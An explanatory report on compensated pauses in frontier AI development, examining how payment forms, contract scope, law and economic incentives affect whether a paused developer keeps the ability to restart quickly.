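# Whether compensated pauses in AI development preserve latent capability

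## What a compensated pause is, and what "latent capability" means

A compensated pause is a halt to specified frontier AI development in return for a payment or other benefit from any source. Frontier development is work on models at or near the level of the most capable ones in existence. The benefit can be money, computing power ("compute"), or permission to keep earning from models the developer has already built. If the benefit is compute, or permission to use compute for approved work, the arrangement is a compute-for-pause scheme.

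In a simple compensated pause, a government pays an AI company to stop training new models for one year. If the company fully honours the contract, the government gets a year in which that company trains no new models, but the company keeps its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), its research staff and its chips.

The payment certainly buys a year without new training runs at that company, but it may not delay the company's next model by a year. The delay could be much shorter, because the researchers can spend the year working out better methods, the chips on sale a year from now will probably be faster, and the company still owns everything it needs to restart. It could also be longer than a year if half the team leaves. The length of the delay depends largely on which activities the pause stops.

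### How a frontier model gets made

In the first phase, pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of data. The model picks up its general abilities this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, a 2024 summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pretraining can last months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips.

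Post-training then refines the pretrained model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. After safety tests, the developer's own staff can use the model, often to help build the next one, and the developer can release it to customers. Running a finished model to produce answers is called inference. It also needs chips, and it brings in the revenue.

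These stages are easier to separate than the list suggests. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis on Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had announced but not released. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it internally to generate training data and score outputs for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is one firm's account, and other outlets reported disappointing results from large training runs at the time. If this account is right, a ban on release alone would not have stopped Anthropic from using Opus to develop Sonnet.

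A ban on pretraining alone also leaves a gap, because developers can still apply other techniques to the models they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more compute while it generates an answer.

A pause could also stop all training and leave only inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests requiring companies to use 100% of their compute to serve outside customers. This would make frontier training impossible but let companies keep earning revenue. Some progress could still continue under the proposal, as it acknowledges, because companies might generate training data early and stockpile it, and human engineers would go on making inference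 cheaper.

The list of activities that must stop is the scope of the pause, and proposals differ enormously on it:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would stop training runs above a set amount of compute, which it measures in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that adds restrictions on research, including any that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread training across scattered machines. Without those restrictions, better methods would let developers do more below the threshold.
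- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a pause on AI research and development as a whole, as a first step towards an international deal.

Actual halts have been narrower than any of these. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*), and Anthropic delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). The word "pause" alone doesn't make clear what stops. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announces the Anthropic delay, which many headlines then called a pause.

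### Latent capability and restart time

The company in the example has a capability pipeline, which consists of the weights, data, code, staff, chips and suppliers that let it produce its next model. Latent capability is what the company could build or deploy after the pause with what it still has, though it is not doing so now.

The claim that a paused developer retains latent capability means little without a time attached. A company with its weights intact might be able to release an already finished model within days, run a new round of reinforcement learning within weeks, and complete a new pretraining run only after many months. The claim could refer to any of these. Restart time is the time a paused developer needs to return to the work it stopped, at its former pace. Breakout time, a related measure in arms control, is the time needed to get from the permitted state to a specified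 prohibited capability. Dismantlement, the removal or destruction of parts of the pipeline, lengthens the restart time.

Programme momentum is progress that continues during a pause through activities the pause does not stop. Overhang is unused potential, such as new chips or better algorithms, that builds up during the pause and that the developer can use as soon as it ends.

With these the government's purchase becomes a rough sum:

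delay bought = length of pause + restart time − momentum − overhang

Here momentum means the months of ordinary progress the company made anyway, and overhang means the months it saves afterwards by going faster than it otherwise could. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the pause lasts 12 months, restarting takes 2, permitted research achieves what would normally have taken 4, and better chips save 3 more. The government has paid for a 12-month pause, but the company is delayed by only 7 months (12 + 2 − 4 − 3). If most of the staff leave, so that restarting takes 8 months and permitted research achieves only 1, the same contract delays the company by 16 months (12 + 8 − 1 − 3). A new algorithm that the company discovers during the pause could count as either momentum or overhang, but it should be counted only once.

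Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI developer, but some recent models give them values. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a leader and a follower who both comply with a pause while the compute available to them grows. At the start, the follower would need a 12-month sprint to catch up. After 24 months of full compliance, it would need 5.74 months, about half as long. The starting figure is a calibration target, so only the fall is a result of the model. The later figure barely changes, to 5.80 months, when the paper doubles the assumed length of a full-speed run to very advanced AI from 18 months to 36.

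Overhang can benefit the payer if the pause begins early enough, according to the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In that model, a paused lab resumes with more compute than it had and crosses the later milestones faster than it would have at full speed without a pause. It therefore spends less time at each later level, which reduces the danger there. But the pause also adds danger from sitting on the current model, equal to the length of the pause times that model's hazard rate. The two amounts balance for a pause that begins at month 12.8 of the modelled run. An earlier pause lowers total risk, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime, and a later one raises it. AI Futures Project, by contrast, treats overhang as purely harmful when it discusses international agreements, calling idle compute "dry tinder" that could feed a very fast burst of progress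 once a deal collapses.

That result depends on the assumption that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, which seems at least as plausible, the faster catch-up could add risk instead. So overhang reliably shortens the delay a payer buys, but its effect on safety is uncertain.

### Cheating, keeping and progressing

People who worry that a paid pause will leave capability intact may have any of three quite different worries in mind.

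The company might breach the pause contract by secretly conducting a large training run that the contract forbids. The usual responses to this are inspection and penalties.

A developer paid to pause might lawfully keep the means to restart. It could leave its chips installed, keep its engineers employed, and maintain its training code so that it will still run in a year. An inspector could not object, because the contract permits all of this. A payer who wants to prevent it has to require dismantlement in the contract, and presumably pay more for it.

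The company might also make progress lawfully, through work the contract doesn't cover. If the contract prohibits only pretraining, for example, the company could spend the year on reinforcement learning and end up with a markedly better model. Better inspection wouldn't prevent this either, because the contract would have to prohibit more activities.

If the company unveils a much stronger model a month after the pause ends, the payer cannot tell from the model alone whether the company cheated, restarted quickly or never really slowed down. These cases need different remedies. Hiring more inspectors, for example, wastes money if the company's progress was lawful.

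Keeping the means to restart is also weak evidence of a plan to restart. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If those reports are accurate, the company would owe about $414 billion whether or not it trained anything. A developer in that position would keep its compute through a pause because it could not cheaply give it up.

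Some payers would also want the capability kept. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would take roughly a year to catch up, and its case for a domestic slowdown relies on American companies being able to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. For a government that reasons this way, a short restart time is part of what makes the pause acceptable. A foreign government paying for the same pause would probably prefer a slow restart.

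### An early proposal: coordinated pausing

The differences between stopping, keeping and progressing were already visible in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* set out in some detail what a pause by AI developers might involve. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Earlier that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had called for a single six-month moratorium. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Schuett said his scheme differed in that a developer would pause only after failing specific tests, the length would not be arbitrary, and there might be many pauses.

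Under the scheme, developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The first developer then contains the model, investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which the paper suggests might be higher than the one that triggered the pause.

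The scope is broad for its time. Developers would halt training of the failed model and of similar ones, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They would hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should also stop doing the research, writing that they "arguably" should. This leaves programmes considerable room to keep their momentum, as does a footnote citing earlier advice that developers plan in advance how to use vacant computing resources for other projects.

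The investigation step raises a further difficulty, because the developer may make the failed model safer using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same techniques that the pause forbids as development. The paper acknowledges that such safety methods can also improve capabilities, and it proposes limits on data and compute during the pause, as well as a ceiling on acceptable capability gains. These measures might work, but whether an experiment is allowed would then depend on its purpose, which is much harder for an outsider to check than whether a large training run took place.

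Alaga and Schuett also anticipated overhang, which they call "discontinuous scaling". Developers confined to small models might refine their methods, then combine them with full computing power as soon as the pause ends, producing a sudden jump in capabilities. They propose designing the restrictions to slow capabilities research as well as deployment.

A pause might lose a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue and weaken its market position. The paper proposes four versions of the scheme, which rely on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor and the law. None of them compensates the developer for its losses. The proposal uses money as a penalty instead, and the paper notes a weakness in this, which is that a developer could pay the fine instead of pausing.

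### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have paid an AI developer to pause, at least on the public record up to early December 2026. Anthropic itself decided to delay training its latest model, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Any claim about how a compensated pause would affect latent capability is therefore an inference from other evidence.

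Written proposals and economic theory can show which terms would reward a developer for staying ready to restart, but not how strongly a real company would respond. The voluntary halts of 2026 involved the relevant technology and firms, but they were short and the companies chose their scope, so they are better evidence of what developers prefer to keep running than of what a payer could get them to stop. Older cases in which states accepted benefits for freezing nuclear programmes, or firms and farmers took money not to produce, are direct evidence of how people behave when paid to hold back. They apply least well to AI where the physical asset matters most, because a company that hands over its model weights may have kept a copy, which a state cannot do with a reactor.

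## Who would pay for a pause, and in what form

The simplest compensated pause would be a government paying a developer cash to stop training, but most of the detailed proposals use other forms of compensation. AI Futures Project lists subsidies among the possible ways to slow AI development, then works out a scheme in which companies fund themselves through sales to customers. Other authors would offer countries access to chips. The form of compensation matters for latent capability because each benefit leaves the recipient with different parts of its pipeline, and some benefits add to that pipeline.

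### Cash, and when the US government might owe it

A cash deal could be very expensive. Anthropic has reportedly made non-cancellable computing commitments of about $414 billion over a decade, or roughly $41 billion a year if the payments are even. A government that covered those commitments would spend that much on this one company before compensating it for any lost profit. It could pay far less if the company kept selling its existing models.

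If the US government ordered a halt instead of buying one, it might still owe money, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for private property it takes for public use. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts might apply the clause to laws that force AI companies to disclose secrets. What follows extends that analysis to a halt.

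A company would first have to show that it owns the kind of property the law protects. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets qualify. This matters to AI developers because copyright and patent law fit their main assets badly. Model weights, for instance, come from a mathematical process rather than a human author, so trade secrecy is often their only legal protection.

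The court would then ask whether the regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If so, it is automatically a taking. If the property keeps some value, the court applies the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York*, weighing how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action had the character of a classic seizure. Musser admits that the meaning of the last factor is "often mysterious".

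A one-year ban on new training runs would probably not be a total wipeout, since the company could keep selling access to its models and renting out its chips. The company would have a better argument under *Penn Central*, because it built its data centres expecting to train on them. An order to delete or publish the weights would be much closer to a wipeout. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. One of the two judges in the majority reasoned that publishing a trade secret destroys it entirely. The other thought the wipeout rule should apply only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

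If courts followed this reasoning for AI, the government's duty to pay would be strongest for dismantlement and weakest for a pause that lets the company restart quickly afterward. That gives a government with a tight budget a reason to choose the pause that preserves the most latent capability.

The government also has ways to avoid paying. It can take property in an emergency without compensation, and states have more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. A halt ordered after a serious AI incident might qualify under either exception, though Musser thinks only litigation will settle how far they reach. He also advises legislators to include a procedure for claiming compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a scheme that required companies to arbitrate the value of their secrets before going to court. A pause law could use the same procedure, with an arbitrator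 setting the compensation.

AI companies are willing to try this argument. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI used the Takings Clause to challenge a California law requiring developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. An earlier claim by TikTok is closer to the case of a pause. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, describes how a federal law required TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to sell the app to a company based in a non-adversarial country or see it banned, and how TikTok argued that this was an uncompensated taking. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in December 2024 because a sale would have left ByteDance with something of value.

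In June 2026 the US government forced a kind of halt. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. The model went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, which mentions no compensation. As the programme describes it, the letter concerned access to a finished model, so Anthropic still had the weights and could presumably go on training others.

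### Permission to keep selling

AI Futures Project's rule that all compute must serve outside customers costs the government almost nothing, because the customers pay for the compute. Any chips a company can't use for customer work stand idle. The group sees this full pause as a stopgap and would then prefer a looser rule, with minimums of perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.

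The looser rule would require a company with 100,000 chips to use at least 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for published safety research. The company could use the remaining 5,000 for anything, including training a stronger model. AI Futures Project also assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5,000 chips of ordinary research would. So even if everyone obeys the rule, capabilities research would get the equivalent of about 10% of the company's chips.

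ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a lab that gives up a large share of its research compute loses a smaller share of its capability. If each step needed ten times the compute of the one before, to use an invented figure, a lab that cut its compute by 90% would be one step behind where it would otherwise have been.

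An obvious way around the rule is for a company to sell computing time to a friendly outside firm, which has the model generate training data or attempt reinforcement learning tasks and then sells the scored results back. All of this would formally count as customer work. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data. It suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify compliance if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies with the access of privileged employees.

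These rules would not fix the full pause's two admitted weaknesses, stockpiled training data and cheaper inference. A company could start training on its stockpile as soon as the pause ended. Its engineers would want to make inference cheaper anyway, because that raises profits. Their work would also help with training, because each attempt at a task in reinforcement learning is inference. If they halve the computation needed for an answer, the company can run about twice as many attempts on the same chips after the pause.

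Whether permitted revenue would fully compensate a company is uncertain. The company might earn more at first, because chips that had been training models could serve paying customers instead. But there may not be enough demand to use the extra chips, and the product would get older every month. The ChinaTalk analysis predicts that US labs would lose revenue under such rules, though not necessarily to Chinese labs. The market would determine how much compensation each company received, so a company with popular models would benefit from a pause, while one that had spent heavily on its next model might not.

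### Computing power for safety work

Safety research on large models needs a lot of compute, so a funder might offer compute as the reward for stopping other work. AI Futures Project's 25% minimum is similar, and a company could also meet it by donating computing time to outside safety nonprofits. The company would be supplying its own chips in that case, whereas a government could supply extra ones.

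Compensating a developer with compute would supply the input that the pause restricts, because chips used for safety experiments can also train new models. If the government delivers hardware, the developer finishes the pause with a larger cluster than it had at the start, and the compensation adds to the overhang. Time in a government-controlled data centre would be safer, because the government can cut off access.

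Even borrowed compute can produce results that the developer keeps. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it doubts that a regulator could separate them, because the company knows much more about its own work. It proposes requiring publication instead. A company that used the safety allocation for capabilities research would then pay for all the compute and share the findings with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so.

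However, a company that must publish everything will probably keep its best code out of its safety experiments, so the research may reveal little about its most advanced models. AI Futures Project would permit some redactions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. The group also considers a private alternative, in which auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate what the company would gain by using its findings in frontier models.

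Publishing the findings solves only part of the problem. It prevents any one company from gaining a private lead, but every developer can still use the findings when the pause ends and may restart with better methods.

### Benefits between states

States can also receive compensation. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a bargain modelled loosely on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting weapons. Member states would regulate frontier AI within their borders to common safety standards, and the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, partly to compensate the others for the burden of regulating. The benefits could include cheap access to existing models, dedicated computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access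 to frontier chips and software.

The scheme therefore combines a reward with a threat. It isn't strictly a pause, because members could keep developing systems that met the standards, and many recipients would have no frontier programme to stop. Those recipients would be paid for promising not to start a dangerous one.

O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Some of the benefits he discusses are therefore safer to offer than others. A provider can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but it can't easily recover chips in another country's data centre, and it can never be sure of recovering a copied file of weights.

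Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe how such a payment might lead a state to hold back. A state that trusts the promise of shared profits and technology may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race. But they also cite models in which sharing technology intensifies racing, because it gives a lagging state a real chance of winning. A state that gave up its own programme and came to rely on the benefits would also be more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew them.

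LawAI's September 2026 article *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* proposes the most direct exchange of compute for a pause between rivals. Throttling means holding back Chinese AI, chiefly through US controls on chip exports. Under the proposal, China would accept a ban on using AI to automate AI research, as part of a slowdown that binds both countries. In return, the United States would open the world's chip supply to China on equal terms with itself.

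Without a deal, LawAI argues, China has fewer chips but can work on better algorithms and hope for a breakthrough that makes a small stock of chips as useful as a large one. If it accepted the ban while the export controls stayed, it would give up that chance and still be short of chips. That would be worse for China than no deal, so LawAI concludes that any deal must include concessions on the controls.

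This reward depends on an existing penalty. LawAI does not want the United States to lift the controls in advance, because they provide leverage in the negotiation. It also does not want the controls used to force China to accept permanent American supremacy, which it thinks would be a poor basis for a lasting relationship. It accepts that China might catch up or even take the lead, and cites the nuclear treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled for rough parity.

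The drawback for latent capability is severe, because China would keep its whole pipeline and could add chips to it throughout the pause. If the deal collapsed after three years, China would have three years of purchases ready to use. In an earlier plan, AI Futures Project proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" out of concern about idle compute under international agreements. LawAI's article offers no comparable safeguard, although parity would at least leave the United States with a large stock of its own.

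The reward is also worth less if China can get the chips anyway. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this objection, citing reports of widespread smuggling. It also argues that more efficient algorithms have made raw computing power less decisive. The US has since tightened the controls with a November 2026 rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the compute that Chinese firms can rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

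If the rule works, an offer to lift it would be more valuable compensation, but might also be harder to make. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media expects Congress to attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, and a president can't simply trade away restrictions that Congress has written into law.

### Paying the staff

A payment to a company may not reach the people who could restart its work. Many AI researchers receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose a researcher holds $1.2 million in shares and a pause halves the share price. She loses $600,000 even if her salary continues, and a competitor that hasn't paused can offer her shares with better prospects.

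*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author disclaims inside knowledge of AI companies, argues that employee incentives give these companies a strong reason never to pause. It suggests that a sudden pause could provoke a staff backlash like the one after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. It recommends early warning, other projects for the affected staff, and paid time off, possibly for several years. Commenters add that companies should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value through a pause, and could buy back shares that staff already hold.

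Retention payments preserve latent capability on purpose. They keep the team together so that the company can restart quickly. A payer who wanted a slow restart might prefer to let the staff leave, but if only one company has paused, those staff may take their knowledge to a rival and speed up its work. If the whole industry has paused, staff have fewer places to go, so retention payments do more to keep the company ready to restart than to protect the pause.

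One commenter doubts that paying experts not to work on AI can succeed for long. The commenter argues that skilled people are scarce mainly because few have had access to large clusters of chips, and that tens of thousands of newcomers will learn the same skills if other companies keep building.

### Agreements between companies

Companies could try to arrange a pause among themselves, with those that gain compensating those that lose. In the United States, such an arrangement would be legally dangerous even without a payment. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California.

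Paying subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which reduces the value of what subscribers pay for, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when the leading labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

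It is up to the court to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, but the legal risk doesn't depend on this case. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a coordinated slowdown can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. An existing law that shelters some joint research gives only partial protection. A payment from one developer to another would presumably increase the risk, because it would resemble the payments drug makers have used to delay generic competitors.

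Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. A pause that the government orders or buys from each company separately therefore looks safer than one the companies negotiate together.

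### What each scheme leaves in place

None of the main schemes requires a developer to destroy its weights or give up its chips, though a cash contract could add such a term. The entries for cash and granted compute describe general forms of payment because no detailed proposal exists for either.

| Scheme | Who pays, and with what | What must stop | What the recipient still has |
|---|---|---|---|
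| Cash contract | A government, with money | The activities the contract names | Weights, data, code and chips, unless the contract says otherwise; staff who choose to stay |
| Full pause with sales allowed (AI Futures Project) | Customers, with ordinary revenue | All frontier training | The whole pipeline, plus stored data and cheaper inference |
| 70% customers, 25% published safety research (AI Futures Project) | Customers, with ordinary revenue | Most capabilities research | The whole pipeline and a small research programme |
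| Compute granted for safety work | A government, with chips or computing time | Frontier training outside the approved work | The existing pipeline, plus any chips delivered |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Leading AI states, with model access, computing capacity or cash | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards | Its domestic AI industry and any assets it can't be made to return |
| Chips in exchange for pacing (LawAI) | The United States, with access to chips | Using AI to automate AI research | The whole pipeline, plus newly bought chips |
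| Payments to staff | The developer, with paid leave, cash or share buybacks | The staff's work on stronger models | An experienced team that can restart quickly |

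## How the terms of payment affect the incentive to stay ready

A contract that lets a developer keep its chips, code and staff does not oblige the developer to look after them. Engineers leave, code stops working with newer software, and preventing either costs money every month. A paused company will probably spend that money if it expects a fast restart to be worth more than the upkeep, and some forms of payment make a fast restart much more valuable than others.

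### Mothballing a drillship

Economists call this mothballing. An owner stops using a plant or ship for a while but spends enough on upkeep to use it again later. In the standard model, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, the owner pays once to mothball the asset, pays a smaller running cost while it sits idle, and pays again to reactivate it. The owner can also scrap it.

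*Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, by Martin and Brandão, applies the model to drillships, which oil companies rent by the day. A large drillship earned about $620,000 a day at the end of 2012 and $200,000 by the end of 2016. By December 2018, owners had idled 52 of the world's 109 drillships.

Martin and Brandão put the cost of mothballing a drillship at $2 million, upkeep at about $5.5 million a year and reactivation at $60 million. Scrapping the ship would bring in about $31 million, but a new one costs $346.5 million. Ignoring interest and the ship's ageing, an owner who will need a ship again would have to leave the old one idle for more than 45 years before scrapping and replacing it became cheaper. These figures fit Martin and Brandão's advice that owners hold on to their idle ships, even though rental rates at the time were too low to justify reactivating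 them.

The owners also chose how ready to keep their idle ships. They kept 34 of them "warm", which typically means laying off only some of the crew, and 18 "cold", with no crew. Because stopping and restarting both cost money, owners tend to keep a ship working after its revenue has fallen below its costs, and to leave it idle for some time after revenue has recovered. Economists call this hysteresis.

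A paused AI developer faces a similar choice, but the shipowner can restart whenever the market improves, while the developer has to wait for the pause to end.

### A model of a paused developer

The following model is a simplification for illustration, and all of its figures are invented. It needs four quantities:

- m is the monthly cost of staying ready, counting only spending that the company could avoid.
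- λ (lambda) is the chance that the pause ends in any given month, so the expected length of the pause is 1/λ months.
- R is the cost of rebuilding a pipeline that the company has let lapse.
- D is the value the company loses because rebuilding delays its next model.

A company that stays ready expects to pay m for 1/λ months, or m/λ in total. A company that lets its pipeline lapse pays nothing during the pause, then loses R + D when the pause ends. Staying ready is cheaper if m/λ is less than R + D, which is the same as:

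m < λ(R + D)

Discounting future costs at a steady rate doesn't change this condition, because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

Suppose staying ready costs a company $200 million a month, and letting its pipeline lapse would cost it $10 billion. If the company expects a 12-month pause, upkeep would total $2.4 billion, so it stays ready. It would do so at any upkeep below $833 million a month. If it expects a 120-month pause, upkeep would total $24 billion, so it lets the pipeline lapse. It would stay ready for that long only if upkeep were below $83 million a month. At $200 million a month, the company breaks even if it expects the pause to last 50 months.

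The real value of m may be smaller than one would expect from the size of these companies. Anthropic's reported non-cancellable computing commitments don't count towards it, because the company owes that money whether or not it stays ready. Chips that serve paying customers during the pause cover their own costs. For a company that is allowed to keep selling during the pause, m would consist mostly of researchers' pay and the cost of the compute they need to keep the training systems working.

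A fixed payment for not training doesn't change the company's incentive to stay ready. If a government pays the company $5 billion for the year, it gets the money whether or not it stays ready, and readiness still saves it $7.6 billion. A larger payment makes the company more willing to sign the contract, but it doesn't affect what the company does with its engineers afterwards.

There are two exceptions. First, a company that has $1 billion and can't borrow more can afford only five months of upkeep, however profitable readiness would be, so an early payment would preserve capability that would otherwise lapse. Second, the size of the payment may affect how long the pause lasts. If the company can leave the deal at any time, a generous monthly payment gives it a reason to stay, and a longer expected pause makes readiness less worthwhile.

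The incentive to stay ready also depends on whether the company knows when the pause will end. Suppose the $10 billion consists of $2 billion for rebuilding and $8 billion for delay. If the company knows that the pause will last 12 months, and the contract lets it rebuild before then, it can let the team go and hire a new one in time for the restart. That costs $2 billion instead of $2.4 billion in upkeep, and the company loses nothing to delay. So a fixed end date might reduce readiness in the middle of a pause without slowing the restart. That would help a payer who fears that the company will quit the pause halfway through, but not one who wants to delay the next model.

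The company shows the same inertia as the drillship owners. With the same figures, a company that is ready stays ready as long as it expects fewer than 50 more months of pause. A company that has already let its pipeline lapse would rebuild early only if it expected fewer than 40 more months, because rebuilding early avoids the $8 billion cost of delay but still requires spending the $2 billion to rebuild. If the company expects between 40 and 50 months, it keeps doing what it is already doing. If a serious AI accident convinced everyone that the pause would last six years, the team might disperse, and the company would not rebuild it when expectations later settled at 45 months.

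### When readiness raises the next payment

A government that wants the pause to continue will have to renew the contract, and it may offer more to a company that could restart tomorrow than to one that would need two years. Suppose renewals arrive at a monthly rate ρ (rho), and readiness raises each payment by Δ (delta). Readiness then earns an extra ρΔ a month, and the condition becomes:

m < λ(R + D) + ρΔ

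With yearly renewals and a Δ of $2 billion, the extra term is about $167 million a month. In the 120-month case, this raises the threshold from $83 million to $250 million, which is enough for the company to stay ready.

The minimum price of dismantlement in the table is the amount that would compensate the company for having to rebuild later, on top of whatever it receives for not training. The calculation does not include discounting.

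| Expected pause | Renewals | Upkeep at which readiness stops paying | Choice at $200 million a month | Minimum price of dismantlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | $833 million a month | Stay ready | $7.6 billion |
| 12 months | Yearly, $2 billion more if ready | $1 billion a month | Stay ready | $9.6 billion |
| 120 months | None | $83 million a month | Let lapse | Nothing |
| 120 months | Yearly, $2 billion more if ready | $250 million a month | Stay ready | $6 billion |

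In the 120-month case without renewals, the pipeline would have lapsed anyway, so the government pays nothing to have it dismantled. The renewal premium gives the company a reason to maintain the pipeline for a decade, and a government that wanted it dismantled would then have to pay $6 billion.

In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, the economist Bård Harstad (2013) studies a market in which payers do something close to rewarding readiness. His main example is a tropical forest whose owner could profit by cutting it down. A buyer who would lose more from the cutting than the owner would gain could pay the owner to leave the forest standing.

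The buyer benefits as long as the forest stands, so it prefers to pay later. If the owner were sure the buyer would pay soon, the owner would leave the forest standing, and the buyer would have no need to pay. But if the buyer never paid, the owner would cut, so the buyer would want to pay before that happened. Harstad therefore finds that in each period the buyer pays with some probability and the owner cuts with some probability, and each probability is just high enough to leave the other party indifferent between acting and waiting.

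The owner can gain by making cutting more valuable, as an invented example shows. Suppose cutting is worth 10 to the owner, losing the forest would cost the buyer 30, the price of the forest is 20, and both sides value a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now. By Harstad's formulas, the buyer has about an 11% chance of buying in each period, and if it doesn't buy, the owner has about a 17% chance of cutting. The forest ends up safe in only 43% of cases, though a sale would have suited both sides better than cutting. Now suppose the owner builds a logging road that raises the value of cutting to 15, while the price stays the same. The buyer's chance of buying in each period triples to 33%, and the forest ends up safe in 75% of cases. The owner's expected payoff rises by 5.6, from 11.1 to 16.7, while the road added only 5 to the value of cutting.

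So the owner gains by making the threat more attractive to carry out. Harstad finds that the owner has no incentive to make the forest more valuable to the buyer.

The version of the model closest to a compensated pause is the rental market, where the buyer pays for one period of conservation at a time, and the same incentive appears there. When both sides are patient, a more profitable threat makes payment more likely but doesn't change the price. The Δ in the formula can also represent the value of this higher chance of payment. For example, making an $8 billion renewal 25 percentage points more likely is worth $2 billion in expectation.

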